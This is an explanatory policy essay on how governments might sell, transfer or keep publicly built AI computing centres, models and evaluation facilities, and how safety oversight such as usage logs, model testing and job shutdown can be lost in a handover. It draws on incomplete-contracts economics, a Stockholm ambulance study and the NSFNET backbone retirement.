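# Handing over or keeping state-built AI infrastructure: exit designs and safety oversight

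## What does it mean for a state to hand over infrastructure it has built?

Governments regularly build infrastructure that they later stop owning or running. They have passed telephone networks, railways, banks and testing laboratories to private buyers or non-profit bodies. In a handover, the state transfers ownership, operation or both to another body. Under retention, it keeps ownership, operation or some specific power. Governments have recently begun to pay for computing centres for artificial intelligence (AI), AI models, and facilities that test AI systems for dangerous abilities. They will eventually sell, transfer, close or keep each of these. The choice matters for safety because the people who run a computing centre or host a model are often best placed to see how others use it and to switch it off quickly.

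### Ownership, operation and oversight

Ownership is legal title to the infrastructure, which lets the owner sell it and keep the money. Operation is running it day to day, including hiring staff and deciding who gets access. Oversight is the power to check the operator and make it change what it does. Any one of these can change hands without the others, though everyday talk of "public" and "private" infrastructure doesn't distinguish them.

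In Britain, for example, a subsidiary of the private company National Grid used to balance electricity supply and demand in real time. The UK government bought the subsidiary for £630 million and turned it into the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a not-for-profit public corporation overseen by the energy regulator Ofgem. The staff kept their roles and the chief executive stayed on, according to the Institute for Government's *National Energy System Operator (NESO)*. Ownership moved from private to public, but not much else changed. One reason for the purchase was a conflict of interest, because the subsidiary had been giving ministers strategic advice about a system in which its parent company had money at stake.

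Canada, by contrast, transferred both ownership and operation of its civil air navigation system to NAV CANADA, a not-for-profit corporation, on 1 November 1996. *ATC privatization* (2017) puts the price at C$1.5 billion. The state kept oversight through safety rules that Transport Canada, the federal transport ministry, introduced at the same time. NAV CANADA must report incidents ranging from navigation-aid outages to bird strikes, run an internal safety programme under a senior executive, and correct any breach or face enforcement. The transport minister can also order it to maintain or raise service levels in the interest of safety.

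In the American national laboratories, the state leaves operation to outside organizations. For example, a company of the University of Chicago runs Argonne National Laboratory day to day, while the Department of Energy sets the research objectives and keeps the controls needed for safety, security and the careful use of public money. The department's Office of Science traces the model to the Manhattan Project in *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*.

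State ownership does not by itself ensure oversight. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, advises governments in its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2015) to clearly separate the state's role as owner from its role as regulator. Part of the problem is that a regulator causes friction inside government when it takes enforcement action against a body the government controls. A ministry that owns a computing centre also has some reason not to inspect it too closely.

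### Ways out and ways of staying

A state that wants to leave has four main exits.

- Stopping the service. The state closes it, and private suppliers fill the gap if there is demand, as happened when the US National Science Foundation shut down its internet backbone in 1995. GAO's *Terms Related to Privatization Activities and Processes* (1997), a glossary by the audit office of the US Congress, lists this as "service shedding".
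- Sale. The UK sold its stake in the cross-Channel train company Eurostar. Its stated aims, which the OECD's *Guiding principles* for privatisation reproduce, were to maximise net proceeds, be certain of closing the deal and leave the government with as little residual risk as possible.
- Transfer to a non-profit body. NAV CANADA is the standard case.
- Expiry. An arrangement reaches its sunset, an end date set in advance, and nobody renews it. The companies that supply AI chips to India's public programme keep ownership of them and offer discounted access for an initial 36 months, as Sitaraman and Parek (2025) describe in *The Global Rise of Public AI*.

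The forms of retention run from doing everything to doing almost nothing.

- Direct operation. Japan funds and runs ABCI, a computing system open to public researchers and to companies working on AI.
- Contractor operation. The state owns the facility and a private or non-profit body runs it under contract, as Stanford University has run the SLAC physics laboratory since 1962.
- Minority stake. Germany's federal government and its development bank KfW together held about 28.6% of the country's largest telephone company on 30 September 2026, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Shareholder structure*.
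- Special share. This is a share, usually of nominal value, that carries a veto over listed decisions. The US government holds one in U.S. Steel, with which it can block cuts to an $11 billion investment promised by the Japanese buyer.
- Licence. A private body may operate only on conditions that the state sets and can amend. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2024) notes that the creation of NESO required changes to existing energy licences as well as an Act of Parliament.

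These arrangements differ greatly in how much oversight remains, and a sale leaves the least. Under GAO's definition of an asset sale, the government generally "has no role in the financial support, management, or oversight" of what it sold. GAO makes one exception, for industries that tend towards monopoly, where the state may continue to regulate things such as prices.

A state that keeps a partial stake can lose control without anyone deciding that it should. Germany lost its majority of the votes at Deutsche Telekom's shareholder meetings in 2016. The company's *Related-party disclosures* attribute this to higher attendance by other shareholders, and the company now treats the state as having significant influence rather than control. According to the OECD, whether a special share amounts to control depends on the powers attached to it. A veto over moving the headquarters, for example,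 would not let the state find out what a customer had run on the machines the night before.

### What there is to hand over in AI

Public compute is AI computing capacity that the state funds and makes available to chosen users, often university researchers and small companies. Physically, it is a building full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, with power, cooling and software that queues people's jobs. A handover would pass on the building, the machines, the electricity contract and the technicians. It would also pass on the rules about who may use the machines and the records of who has, which are easier to overlook. Sometimes the state never owned any of this. India's programme uses more than 18,000 GPUs from ten companies, and when the contracts end the state will have only the programme's users to transfer.

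A public model is an AI model whose development the state funded or directed. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn a question into an answer. Because the file is easy to copy, a state can sell a model and still keep it, and once the state publishes the weights for anyone to download (open weights), it cannot take them back. In practice, a handover transfers what surrounds the file, such as the licensing rights, the training data, the servers through which the public uses the model, and the job of fixing faults. Different bodies can take on different pieces. Swiss public institutions developed the open model Apertus, while a non-profit called the Public AI Inference Utility gives people access to it over the web, as Taylor and Tan explain in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues for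 keeping the hosting and upkeep of models with institutions that answer to the public, including universities and nonprofits as well as governments.

An evaluation facility is a body with the staff, equipment and access to test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It has the least to sell, because its value lies in its testers, in test questions that developers have not seen, and in agreements under which companies let outsiders probe unreleased models. A company that opens its systems to a government team might well refuse a team that belongs to a competitor. The tests also need constant maintenance. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, becomes contaminated if nobody maintains it. Typically the questions leak into the data on which developers train new models, and a high score then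 no longer shows much about a model.

### The four functions of safety oversight

Safety oversight of any of these consists of four jobs: seeing how people use a system, testing it, intervening when it is dangerous, and paying the staff who do the other three.

Whoever operates the computers is well placed to do much of the safety oversight. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that firms which provide computing power act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. The firms would record who uses how much, verify customers' identities and certain facts about their work, cut off those who break the rules, and protect the models on their machines from theft. From billing data and basic technical data, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing the job used. It would need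 access to the customer's code and data to tell what data went into the training, or whether the customer carried out a particular safety test. Testers therefore need permission to examine that code and data, and a state that owns the centre can make this permission a condition of using it.

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues that the public-compute literature has concentrated on the shortage of machines and skipped the question of who pays for upkeep. Its example is llama.cpp, a free program for running AI models on local machines. Early investment gave the developers some breathing space but did not permanently fund full-time maintenance and release review, and eventually Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, absorbed the firm behind the program. Pay and hiring rules are a further difficulty. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), America's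 contractor-run federal research centres are free of many federal restrictions on pay and hiring, which are widely believed to make it hard to recruit and keep technical staff. This gives a state a reason to hand operation to a contractor even if it wants to keep everything else.

An invented example shows how all four functions can be lost at once. Suppose a government builds a computing centre with 4,000 GPUs outside a provincial city. Researchers describe their projects when they apply for computing time, and the centre logs every job. The terms of use allow a team of six to test any large model before its makers remove the weights from the centre. A duty manager can stop a job within minutes. The ministry pays the six testers out of the centre's annual grant.

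In the fourth year the ministry sells the centre to a cloud company. The sale is well run. An independent valuer sets the price, title to every machine passes cleanly, the technicians keep their jobs, and the auditors have no complaints. Once the company takes over, the logs become its confidential business records, and users move to its standard contract, which has no clause on testing. The duty manager can still stop a job, but now works for a company that loses revenue when that happens, and the ministry has no right to ask for a stop. The testers find other work because their grant ended with the programme. Oversight ends without any minister deciding to end it, because the sale contract covered assets and not the terms of use, six posts and budget line that made up the oversight.

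The ministry could have put the duties into regulation on the day of the transfer, as Canada did. The OECD's privatisation guidance describes a consensus, after decades of sales, that regulation should be in place before the state sells. The guidance is about competition and market rules, so applying it to AI safety is an inference, though a small one. GAO's exception for monopolies would probably not help here, since a cloud centre has competitors.

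A general AI law would reduce the loss, because duties that fall on AI developers apply whoever owns the machines. But such duties can be short-lived. Heim and colleagues based their case study on a US executive order that introduced reporting requirements for large AI training runs. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was signed.

### Four approaches to public AI

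How much a state can hand over depends on how much it held, which varies widely between programmes. Sitaraman and Parek, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, compared public AI programmes in countries including the UK and China and found four approaches, with a single country often using more than one. Their definition of public AI covers government efforts to build chips, cloud computing, models or applications but not regulation, so evaluation facilities do not fit easily into their classification.

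Under *outsourced provision*, the government gets AI resources from private firms by contract, subsidy or donation. The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time and tools, ran mainly on donations from AI firms and other private bodies when Sitaraman and Parek wrote in May 2025. This approach is quick, but it tends to entrench the dominant firms. It also leaves the government knowing less about the technology, which makes it a worse buyer and regulator.

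In *networked collaboration*, the state funds universities, research institutes and non-profits and lets them make most of the technical decisions. New York State does this with Empire AI, a computing centre at the University at Buffalo. The weak point is money, since such networks need long-term funding commitments and extensive coordination to compete with private companies for talent.

In *state-corporate fusion*, the state acts through investment funds and companies that it owns or strongly influences, as in China and the United Arab Emirates. The government has considerable control over what gets built. Outsiders struggle to tell whether a decision serves the public or the individuals involved, especially in the Emirates, where royal family members both invest in AI and head government agencies.

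A *public option*, such as ABCI in Japan, is a service that the state funds and runs itself alongside private ones. It requires sustained spending on staff and equipment, but it also builds the state's own expertise.

Sitaraman and Parek were not writing about exits, but the kind of exit a state faces depends on which of their categories it chose. Only the public option looks like the invented centre above, where the state controls the machines, logs and staff and could lose all three in a sale. In a university network, the operator is already outside government, and the likely exit is the end of a grant. A state that outsourced from the start may reach the end of the contract without ever having had a right to see the logs.

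### Why the question comes up early

Copper telephone lines lasted for decades, so a state could own a network for a generation before it had to think about selling, but AI hardware ages within years. India's GPU contracts have an initial term of only 36 months, and even at the outset there were complaints that the lowest-price tender encouraged bidders to offer chips near the end of their useful life. Britain's Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge came online in 2024, and the next stage of the national plan already aimed to upgrade it. A government that builds a computing centre should expect a bill for replacing its most expensive part within a few years, and the finance ministry will then ask whether to pay it, sell the centre or let it lapse.

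Legislation is slow by comparison. For NESO, the government consulted in 2021, responded in April 2022, passed the Act in October 2023 and opened the new body on 1 October 2024. The process took about three years, as long as India's whole initial term. The US Department of Energy reviews the need for each of its contractor-run laboratories at least once every five years, which is reasonable for a physics laboratory but rather slow for a GPU cluster. If a government starts drafting oversight terms only when it first has to pay for replacement hardware, it will probably have to either sell without those terms or let the machines lose value while it drafts them.

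## When does economic theory say the state should keep ownership?

Even a government that starts drafting early cannot write everything it wants into a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some future situations uncovered, as every long contract does in practice. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) calls the right to decide what happens in those situations the residual control right. He equates ownership with this right, so the owner of an asset decides how to use it in any situation that no contract covers.

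His example is a power plant next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract for coal, but nobody can list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the plant had bought the mine beforehand, the plant's owner could order the mine's manager to dig low-ash coal, and replace a manager who refused.

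If contracts could cover everything, ownership wouldn't matter, because a government could get the same conduct from a private firm as from its own employees. The economic case for keeping ownership therefore depends on how much contracts leave out and what a private owner would do in those areas.

Contracts often leave parts of safety unspecified. American prison contracts in the 1990s drew on 463 standards from the American Correctional Association, some as specific as the time between meals. But Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, point out that the standard on physical force is vague. It permits force for purposes such as self-defence and preventing escapes, "only as a last resort", and the guard decides what that means. The standards also set the hours of training for guards but hardly mention the quality of the training or the guards.

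A contract for an AI computing centre would probably have similar gaps. It could fix the number of GPUs and how quickly a duty manager must be able to stop a job, but it could hardly specify how hard a tester should look for a dangerous model ability that nobody has thought of yet, or how suspicious an engineer should be before cutting off a paying customer.

### The model, step by step

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny imagine a government that wants a service from a facility, such as a prison, which a single manager runs. The government and the manager agree on a price and a basic service. The manager can then put effort into two kinds of ideas.

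- Effort on cutting costs, e, saves an amount c(e). It also lowers quality, and b(e) is the value of that loss to society.
- Effort on improving quality, i, produces a gain β(i), after subtracting what the improvement costs to provide.

Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. The contract is loose enough that neither kind of idea breaches it. The government and the manager can both see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, so they can't write a contract that pays for it.

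Society does best when the manager adds effort until the last unit returns exactly what it costs. In symbols, c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1, where the prime mark means the gain (or loss) from one more unit of effort.

A private owner can carry out a cost-cutting idea without asking anyone. The owner keeps the whole saving and the government bears the whole loss of quality, b(e), so the owner ignores that loss and continues until c′(e) = 1, which is too much cutting. An improvement in quality earns the owner nothing unless the government agrees to pay extra. The model assumes that the owner and the government split the gain equally, so the owner stops at ½β′(i) = 1 and improves quality too little.

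A public manager needs the government's approval for either kind of change, and the two bargain over the net gain, which is the saving minus the harm. The harm therefore affects the manager's choices again. But the manager's bargaining position is weak, because the government could appoint someone else and still carry out part of the idea. The manager receives half of λ, the share of the gain that depends on this particular manager, so effort stops at (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1. As a result, the manager puts too little effort into both kinds of change.

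Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership. Quality can be higher or lower, because a private owner cuts more corners and also has more reason to invent improvements.

"Ownership" here means the residual control right, not legal title. Hart and colleagues treat a company with a franchise to run a state-owned prison as its owner until the franchise ends. By the same logic, a government that keeps title to a computing centre but leases out the right to run it has privatised it for the length of the lease, except for any powers the lease reserves. America's contractor-run laboratories fall in between, because the Department of Energy reserves substantial powers over them.

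### A worked example

Suppose that effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) = 4√e million euros, and that the harm to quality is a fraction θ (theta) of the saving. This example leaves out effort on quality. Let λ be ½, so that the public manager captures a quarter of any net gain.

The private owner maximises 4√e − e by choosing e = 4. This saves 8, takes 4 in effort and causes harm worth 8θ, so society gains 4 − 8θ.

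The public manager chooses effort e to maximise a quarter of the net gain, less effort, or (1 − θ)√e − e. The best choice is √e = (1 − θ)/2, so the saving is only 2(1 − θ). Society's gain, net of harm and effort, is 1.75(1 − θ)².

| θ | Private ownership | Public ownership | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.75 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.40 | 1.12 | 2.56 |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.31 |
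| 0.6 | −0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | −2.40 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

In this example, private ownership is better than public ownership only while θ is below 3/7. Above 1/2, private ownership does more harm than good, whereas public ownership always produces a small gain.

In a handover of AI infrastructure, θ would be the oversight lost per unit of money saved. Say a new owner saves €1 million a year by no longer keeping detailed usage logs. If the expected harm from losing the logs is €300,000 a year, θ is 0.3 and the state should sell. If the expected harm is €600,000, θ is 0.6 and the state should keep the centre. Estimating the harm is the hard part, because the logs matter mainly for rare and serious events.

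The threshold doesn't depend much on how good public managers are. If the public manager is irreplaceable and captures half of the net gain, the threshold falls to 1/3. If the manager captures nothing and makes no effort, it rises to 1/2. The exact fractions depend on the square root, and they shouldn't be used for a real centre. The example also departs from Hart and colleagues' assumption that each extra unit of effort does at least as much harm as the one before. Here it does less, although each manager still has a single best choice. Leaving out effort to improve quality favours the state, because private owners make more of that effort.

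### When each form wins

Hart and colleagues find that private ownership is clearly better in two situations. In the first, cutting costs does little harm to quality, as with rubbish collection. In the second, there is little room to cut costs and public employees have weak incentives to innovate. Hart and colleagues also favour private weapons makers, because a government can test a weapon against detailed performance requirements and innovation matters a great deal.

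Public ownership is better when the harm from cutting costs nearly cancels the saving, and either quality improvements are unimportant or public managers have almost as much reason to make them as private managers do. Hart and colleagues place prisons, especially maximum-security ones, in this category, along with the police and the armed forces. On nuclear weapons, they argue that a government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but would have to wait for a private company to clearly breach its contract, by which time it might be too late. This argument seems to me to apply to AI better than the rest of the paper, because a dangerous training run may also call for action on suspicion alone. Governments can try to write that power into a contract through a step-in right.

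Competition strengthens the case for private ownership. If customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, an owner who cuts corners loses money, and in the extreme case private supply gives the best possible result. Schools come fairly close to this case. Hospitals are further from it because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. Competition would fail for prisons if prisoners did the choosing, since they would favour prisons that tolerated drugs and gangs and made escape easy.

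Cloud computing has plenty of competition, which should keep prices down and service reliable. But competition is unlikely to protect safety oversight, roughly as in the case of prisons. Most of the harm from unsafe use falls on other people, and a customer with something to hide will prefer the data centre with the weakest checks.

A government that uses private firms also has to decide whether one firm should both build and run a facility. Hart (2003) models this choice in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*. A builder who will also pay the running costs has a reason to build well, but also to build in savings that lower the quality of the service. Hart concludes that a single contract suits cases where the government can specify the service well but not the building, and that separate contracts suit the reverse. He guesses that separate contracts suit prisons and schools. They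 probably suit a computing centre too, because its hardware is much easier to specify than its oversight.

### A test with ambulances

The 1997 paper's evidence about prisons was weak. In a comparison of three Tennessee prisons over fifteen months, the private one reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 in the public ones, but the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, ran a far better test using ambulances in Stockholm County.

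In a 1998 article, Shleifer argued that private firms tend to cut quality where competition, customer choice and reputation are weak. Stockholm's ambulance service fits that description. Private firms bid for five-year contracts and then worked alongside a public provider, with no new entrants until the contracts ended. Patients couldn't choose a crew. Dispatchers sent the nearest suitable ambulance regardless of who owned it, so whether a patient got a public or private one depended largely on which vehicles were free.

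The data cover about 1.1 million call-outs between 2009 and 2016. Private stations were mostly in the suburbs and public ones mostly in the inner city, so Knutsson and Tyrefors compared patients who called from the same small area, about 190 by 130 metres. Within these areas, the two groups of patients differed significantly in only two of 36 characteristics that predated the ambulance's arrival, such as age and earlier diagnoses, about as many as chance would produce.

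Private crews did better than public ones on what the contracts covered. They were 8% faster to respond to a dispatch and 7% faster to reach the patient, and the county could fine firms for slow responses. They also cost about a fifth less, at €93.90 an hour against €116.70 for the public provider. But the contracts set no conditions on patients' health, and the private crews' patients were 1.4% more likely to die within three years (0.42 percentage points, from a base of 31%), or about 420 extra deaths for each year of service.

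The likely cause is staffing. Private firms relied more on overtime and temporary staff and gave less training on the job. Their crews left 32% more patients at home and diagnosed fewer cardiovascular conditions. The two kinds of crew did not differ for cardiac arrest, which is difficult to miss. Some of the staffing comparisons rest on small numbers, so the explanation is less certain than the result about deaths.

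Knutsson and Tyrefors conservatively value the lost years of healthy life at a quarter of the service's total cost, or about €10 million on an annual bill of €41.6 million. Private provision saved about €6.2 million a year, which gives a rough estimate of 1.7 for θ. Hart and colleagues had assumed that θ never exceeds 1. The savings figure is the less reliable of the two, because it compares hourly prices in different parts of the county.

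Studies of other services have found different results. Bergman and colleagues found lower mortality in private nursing homes than in public ones in Sweden, and Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that customer choice may explain the contrast. Reputation could also restrain a private operator of AI infrastructure, but only if outsiders eventually learn what it did, and skipped tests leave little evidence.

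### Objections and replies

Public managers also try to cut corners, but in Hart and colleagues' model they can't, because the government must approve each saving and takes the harm into account. A finance ministry that approved every saving without considering safety would remove that protection. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* criticises the model for simply assuming that public managers are easier to replace. It traces their weak incentives to a lack of control rights and to the looser budgets that governments allow their own bodies. Schmidt (1995) models privatisation as a way for a government to commit itself to a hard budget and to rewarding managers who cut costs. If these papers are right, a state-owned computing centre that has to break even may lose some of the caution that justified public ownership.

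Governments are not always benevolent either, and Hart and colleagues find that the effect on privatisation depends on the vice. Corrupt politicians sell too much. A company will pay a bribe for a facility because owning it secures a share of future gains, while nobody pays much for a warden's job that the government can take away the next day. Politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs sell too little. Lazy politicians write bad contracts and fail to enforce them, and a sale locks those contracts in. A computing centre offers few jobs and a lot of expensive hardware that a well-connected firm might buy cheaply, so corruption looks like the bigger danger.

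The most serious objection is that the state can regulate a private firm instead of owning it. Hart and colleagues reply that a regulation is itself an incomplete contract and leaves similar gaps. Regulation also has to be enforced. ESMOR, a private firm, ran an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, where it hired former warehouse guards, broke its promises on training and told staff not to share information with the government officials on site. The immigration service did less than it could have to enforce the contract. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The case weakens the argument for regulation, but it also weakens the argument for state ownership, since an agency too weak to enforce a contract might not run a detention centre well either.

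Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made the theoretical version of this objection in 1999, showing that a clever enough contract can make people reveal what a court cannot see. In the coal example, the mine's manager announces her costs, and the power plant may challenge the figure. If it does, she pays a large fine to a third party and then decides whether to supply coal at a price below the cost she announced. If she accepts, she must have lied, and the plant receives the fine. If she refuses, the plant also pays a fine. Both sides do best by being honest, so the contract solves the problem without changing who owns the mine.

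Hart replies in his Nobel lecture that he knows of no one who has ever used such a contract. He admits that defending his theory while assuming full rationality requires other assumptions he isn't comfortable with, and his later work drops full rationality instead. In *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, Schmitz drops the assumption that both sides have the same information, and finds that ownership then matters even when the parties can write incentive contracts. These responses change different assumptions, and the theory's foundations remain unsettled.

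Whether better contracts are enough is partly an empirical question, and evidence from Stockholm may help to answer it. The county has since changed its requirements for ambulance firms, and *Procure Better*, a project that Tyrefors leads at the Swedish economics institute IFN, examines whether the change fixes the quality problem.

Hart doubts that non-profit ownership fully solves the problem. A non-profit has no shareholders to collect the savings, but it can spend them on higher salaries. No non-profit competed for Stockholm's ambulance contracts, so the ambulance study can't show whether he is right.

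## What did the United States keep and lose when it handed over the internet's backbone and domain names?

In Hart's theory, trouble comes from situations the contract doesn't cover. The US government ran into one in 1990 with the firms that operated its main internet network. Since the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds research, had paid for NSFNET, a high-speed network that first linked supercomputer centres and later served more than 200 colleges and universities. It was the internet's backbone, connecting the regional networks that campuses joined. In 1987 the NSF chose Merit, a non-profit that ran a network for Michigan's universities, to rebuild and operate the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. They could bid $14 million, against rival bids of $25 million and $40 million, because IBM, MCI and the State of Michigan offered to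 contribute about $20 million in total. The agreement did not cover commercial use of the network, as Kesan and Shah point out in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001), a legal study of how the government gave up the backbone and then the domain names.

### How the contractor got ahead

In June 1990 the partners told the NSF that they were setting up a non-profit company, Advanced Network Services (ANS), to run the backbone for them. On 10 September Stephen Wolff, the NSF official in charge of networking, agreed by letter that ANS could also connect commercial customers. When the partners announced the company a week later, neither they nor the NSF mentioned that permission.

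This permission was valuable because the NSF's rules limited the backbone to traffic that supported research and education, so other companies had to build separate networks for business customers. ANS could now sell businesses a connection over the same physical lines as NSFNET, and it set up a for-profit arm in May 1991 to do so. The agreement became public only when a competitor asked the NSF for the documents, about a year after Wolff's letter.

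Meanwhile, several commercial networks had created the Commercial Internet Exchange, where they passed traffic to one another. ANS refused to join on the standard terms, which made business sense because joining would have let its rivals reach NSFNET's users too. In March 1992 the head of one rival told Congress that the NSF's decision was like "giving a federal park to K-mart". ANS connected provisionally that June and became a full member in February 1994.

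The NSF's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reviewed the affair in 1993. Investigators found no record of why the agency had let ANS sell access, and had to reconstruct the reasons from interviews two years later. They found no sign that anyone senior had reviewed the decision, and concluded that the NSF should have announced it. But they did not find that commercial use itself was wrong, since more users would make the network more useful to researchers, so the choice may well have been defensible despite the indefensible way the NSF made it.

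Kesan and Shah argue that the NSF should have invited bids for the right to sell commercial access, because several capable companies already existed. They sort the failures of both internet handovers into three groups: unfair procedure, poor management of competition, and neglect of how the technology itself shapes what its owners can do. The ANS affair combined the first two. The NSF later improved its procedure. In June 1992 it published a draft plan to replace the backbone, which drew more than 200 pages of comments, including some from ANS's competitors.

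### Building the replacement first

The National Science Foundation (NSF) could have sold NSFNET to ANS, but ANS would then have started with every important customer already connected. The NSF decided instead to close the backbone and let several commercial ones take over. Its 1993 call for proposals, *Network Access Point Manager Routing Arbiter Regional Network Providers*, set out the new design and offered about $18 million a year for four parts of it.

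- Exchange points, called network access points, where any network could meet others and hand over traffic. The NSF eventually backed four, in California, Chicago, New York and Washington.
- A routing arbiter, to keep a public database of which networks could be reached by which paths. Networks could use it but didn't have to.
- A very fast new network to link the supercomputer centres, for research and education only.
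- Grants to help the regional networks connect to commercial backbones or directly to the exchange points.

The commercial backbones themselves got nothing, because the NSF expected their customers to pay.

Elise Gerich planned much of the move for Merit, so *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) is an insiders' account. Its tone is fairly proud, but it still records a lot of slippage.

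| Step | Planned date | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange points ready | 15 August 1994 | Washington and New York carried traffic by that autumn; Chicago and California entered service in March 1995 with interim equipment |
| Regional networks leave | 31 October 1994 | None met the date; some were three or four months late |
| Old routing database closes | December 1994 | 8 May 1995 |
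| Backbone closes | 30 April 1995 | 30 April 1995 |

Missouri's network, MOREnet, missed the October deadline by one day. The other late networks were waiting for their new suppliers to install connections, or were reluctant to leave a service that worked. Of the networks attached directly to the backbone, the first to move was Canada's, whose own link supplier had set a date for cutting it off. Once or twice, a network moved, had trouble on its new supplier's backbone and temporarily returned to NSFNET, which was possible only because the old backbone was still running.

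In January 1995 Merit began to close off that option. When a network said it was ready to leave, Merit sent ANS an irrevocable 60-day notice to shut down the equipment at that site. On 28 February Gerich sent notices for 19 locations, all expiring at midnight on 30 April. Traffic still fell more slowly than Merit wanted, so it published a chart of the ten networks sending the most traffic into the backbone.

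Routing was the delicate part of the handover. Since 1989 Merit had kept a database of which routes the backbone should accept from which network. It held more than 40,000 policies, and every two weeks Merit used it to generate about 100 configuration files totalling some 250,000 lines. The new public database's format had no room for some of this information, so Merit proposed a temporary extra field. By December 1994 Merit had converted all the data, and the two databases then ran side by side, with changes to the old one passing automatically to the new one. Engineer Dale Johnson compared the two sets of configuration files line by line and adjusted the software until they matched. The new database replaced the old one a week after the backbone closed.

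By mid-April only seven regional networks had disconnected from NSFNET completely. Others had moved their traffic but kept their old connections as a backup, and Merit worried that these would hide faults until it was too late to fix them. On 14 April it announced that, as a rehearsal, it would cut the remaining connections on Friday 21 April, nine days before the final deadline. Several operators protested. One still sent all its East Coast traffic through NSFNET, and others said they would lose internet access altogether. Merit made separate arrangements for each of them but kept to the final deadline.

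Merit had to postpone the Friday rehearsal. So many networks were changing suppliers at once that some configuration files outgrew the space available and were cut short and corrupted, which Merit discovered in the early hours of the morning. Without a scheduled rehearsal, the fault would probably have appeared during the real shutdown. On 25 April engineers removed most of the remaining connections from the configuration files, and staff in Michigan switched off the machines at midnight on 30 April in each time zone in turn. A table in Kesan and Shah's article gives 30 May as the closing date, but the article's text gives 30 April, as do Harris and Gerich.

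Every intermediate deadline slipped, but the last one held. The irrevocable notices made the closing date credible, and the overlap meant that a late or failed move did little damage. A ministry transferring an AI computing centre could use the same method for oversight. It could require the new operator to run its logging and its procedure for stopping a dangerous job alongside the ministry's own for some months, and hold a rehearsal before giving up its own controls. This is an inference from a network handover, but it seems safe, since it would add a few months of duplicate work.

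### The end of public measurement

NSFNET had also produced the only public traffic statistics for a large national backbone in the United States, and nobody had a firm duty to replace them. Because most of the internet's computers were American and relied on NSFNET, its figures were also a reasonable guide to traffic worldwide. Researchers used them to see how the mix of uses was changing and how new applications affected the network. Claffy, a researcher who specialised in measuring the internet, reported a year after the shutdown in *but some data is worse than others* (1996) that the move to commercial operators had "virtually eliminated" public figures at the national level.

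Traffic statistics were lost for several reasons, without any single company deciding to hide them. The new providers were competing hard on thin margins and could barely keep up with demand, so they saw measurement as a luxury. Their contracts also usually barred them from revealing information about individual customers. NSFNET's statistics had come from reading the addresses on each packet, but the exchange points worked at a lower level and passed traffic along without reading those addresses. In the newest switches, counting traffic reduced the capacity to carry it, so manufacturers could sell a faster machine by leaving out the counters.

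Claffy partly blames the years of public funding. The NSF had paid for the statistics hoping they would lead to useful tools and theories, and no one had to show that the statistics were worth their cost. When the money stopped, providers had no agreed measures, no common format and no proof that collecting the statistics would help them.

In its 1993 call for proposals, the NSF told the managers of the exchange points to provide "appropriate" statistics gathering and reporting, and to specify standards for security and reliability. But the word "appropriate" let the managers decide how much to report. Claffy notes that the NSF asked for few statistics because it did not yet know enough about the technology to specify them. It required more from the operator of the new research network, who had to propose measures of service quality and publish the network's performance continuously. The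 state therefore kept good measurement of the small part of the internet that it still funded.

The United States also lost the one body responsible for faults that crossed from one network to another, a role Merit had held for most of NSFNET's existence. Afterwards each company tracked the faults that began and ended on its own lines, and Claffy found no workable system for those that crossed between networks.

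The NSF's remaining influence over the commercial network came from its grants to regional networks. The grants shrank each year and ended after four, and a regional network could keep its grant only if it bought service from a backbone connected to all three of the NSF's priority exchange points. The backbone companies took no NSF money, so the agency had to influence them through their customers. Claffy calls this the only leverage the agency had to stop the internet from splitting into separate pieces. After selling a computing centre, a government could attach similar conditions to the computing grants it gives universities, for example by paying only for time at centres that admit safety testers, though this leverage would last only as long as the grants.

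The loss of traffic statistics is probably the most useful lesson for AI. Usage logs at a public computing centre resemble NSFNET's traffic records, because the state pays for them, outsiders benefit from them, and a commercial owner would see them mainly as a cost and a privacy risk. A sale contract that asks only for "appropriate" reporting is likely to yield little useful data, as it did for the NSF. The ministry would need to settle the measures, format and budget for reporting while it still runs the machines.

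### A market without an interconnection rule

A network must exchange traffic with other networks to reach their customers. Two backbones that agree to do this are said to peer, and in the early days they usually did so without payment. During the redesign, Mitchell Kapor, who chaired the Commercial Internet Exchange, warned that large networks might refuse to peer with smaller ones. He suggested preventing this through a clause in the NSF's contracts, a binding agreement among the networks, or a rule from an agency such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies. The NSF adopted none of these remedies. It did ask exchange points to charge fair prices for attachment, but networks attached to the same exchange point can still refuse each other's traffic.

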